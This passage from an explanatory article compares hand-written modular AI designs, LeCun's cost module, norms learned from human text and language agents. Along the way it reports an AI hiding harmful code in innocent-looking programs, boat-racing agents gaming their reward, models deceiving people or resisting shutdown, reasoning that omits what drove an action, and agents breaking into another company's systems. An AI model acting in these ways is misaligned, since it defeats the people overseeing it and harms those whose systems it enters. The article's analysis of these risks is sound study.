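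Supporters point to Stockfish, which was already better than any human chess player when it still judged positions by hand-written rules. They also estimate that a general system would need about 100 million lines of code, which they say is about the size of Apple's macOS. The estimate assumes that a person learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, or about 10 million in total, and that each concept takes ten lines of code.

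A large company could afford to have people read that much code, which would take about 200 person-years at 2,000 lines a day. But reviewers could understand each function without knowing how millions of them will behave together. Code from an untrusted writer is also hard to check. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent, and an AI could do the same.

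The larger doubt is whether such a system would work. In a small trial, supporters built a flower recogniser from networks that detected the parts of a flower. It scored a little under 80% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while an ordinary small network scored 92%. The history of perception modules suggests that this gap would grow on harder tasks, and even Stockfish now uses a network to judge positions. Better coding models may make it feasible to write millions of concepts, which no human team could have attempted by hand. But so far there is very little evidence that a general system can do without a large network.

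### Norms learned from human text

All of these proposals assume that designing goals is safer than letting a model pick them up in training. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, sees an advantage in the opposite approach. He told Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing end up with something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A brain-like system that learned by reinforcement from its own experience would lack this starting point and have only the rewards its designers wrote. Marblestone thinks "we may have dodged a bullet" by building language models first.

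An early OpenAI experiment shows that people can write bad rewards even for simple games. Agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. LeCun's agent plans with a world model and would use reinforcement learning only sparingly, but its cost module still needs an explicit formula for goals that a language model partly absorbs from text.

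Bengio and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. People write about wanting to survive, gain influence and mislead their rivals, so a model that learns to imitate them may acquire those drives along with the norms. They cite a growing number of tests in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. Later training adds to the problem when it rewards a model for pleasing its evaluators. Marblestone's argument also applies less well to newer models, because much of their progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. That training can teach a model that started with roughly human norms to collect points, as the boats did.

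In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a related case for language agents, which are scaffolds that store an agent's goals, beliefs and plans as plain text and use a language model to reason about them. Developers can write a goal such as "book the cheapest flight that arrives before noon" instead of turning it into a reward function, and the model will understand most of what they mean. People can also read the agent's plans and edit its goals. A language agent therefore has something like the separate place for goals that modular designs are meant to have, but nobody has to write a cost module from scratch.

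However, the file only partly controls the agent. The model's weights determine how it interprets the text, and training may have given it habits that appear nowhere in the file. Its written reasoning may also omit what led to an action. A goal in plain language can also be incomplete, as a formal specification can. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, their instructions didn't rule out breaking into another company's systems, even though they were easy to read.

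Many language agents exist, so researchers can observe how they fail. But nobody has trained a brain-like reinforcement learner, or built an agent around LeCun's cost module, that can do as wide a range of work. So for now, Marblestone's comparison rests on small experiments like the boat race and on reasoning about how larger systems would behave.
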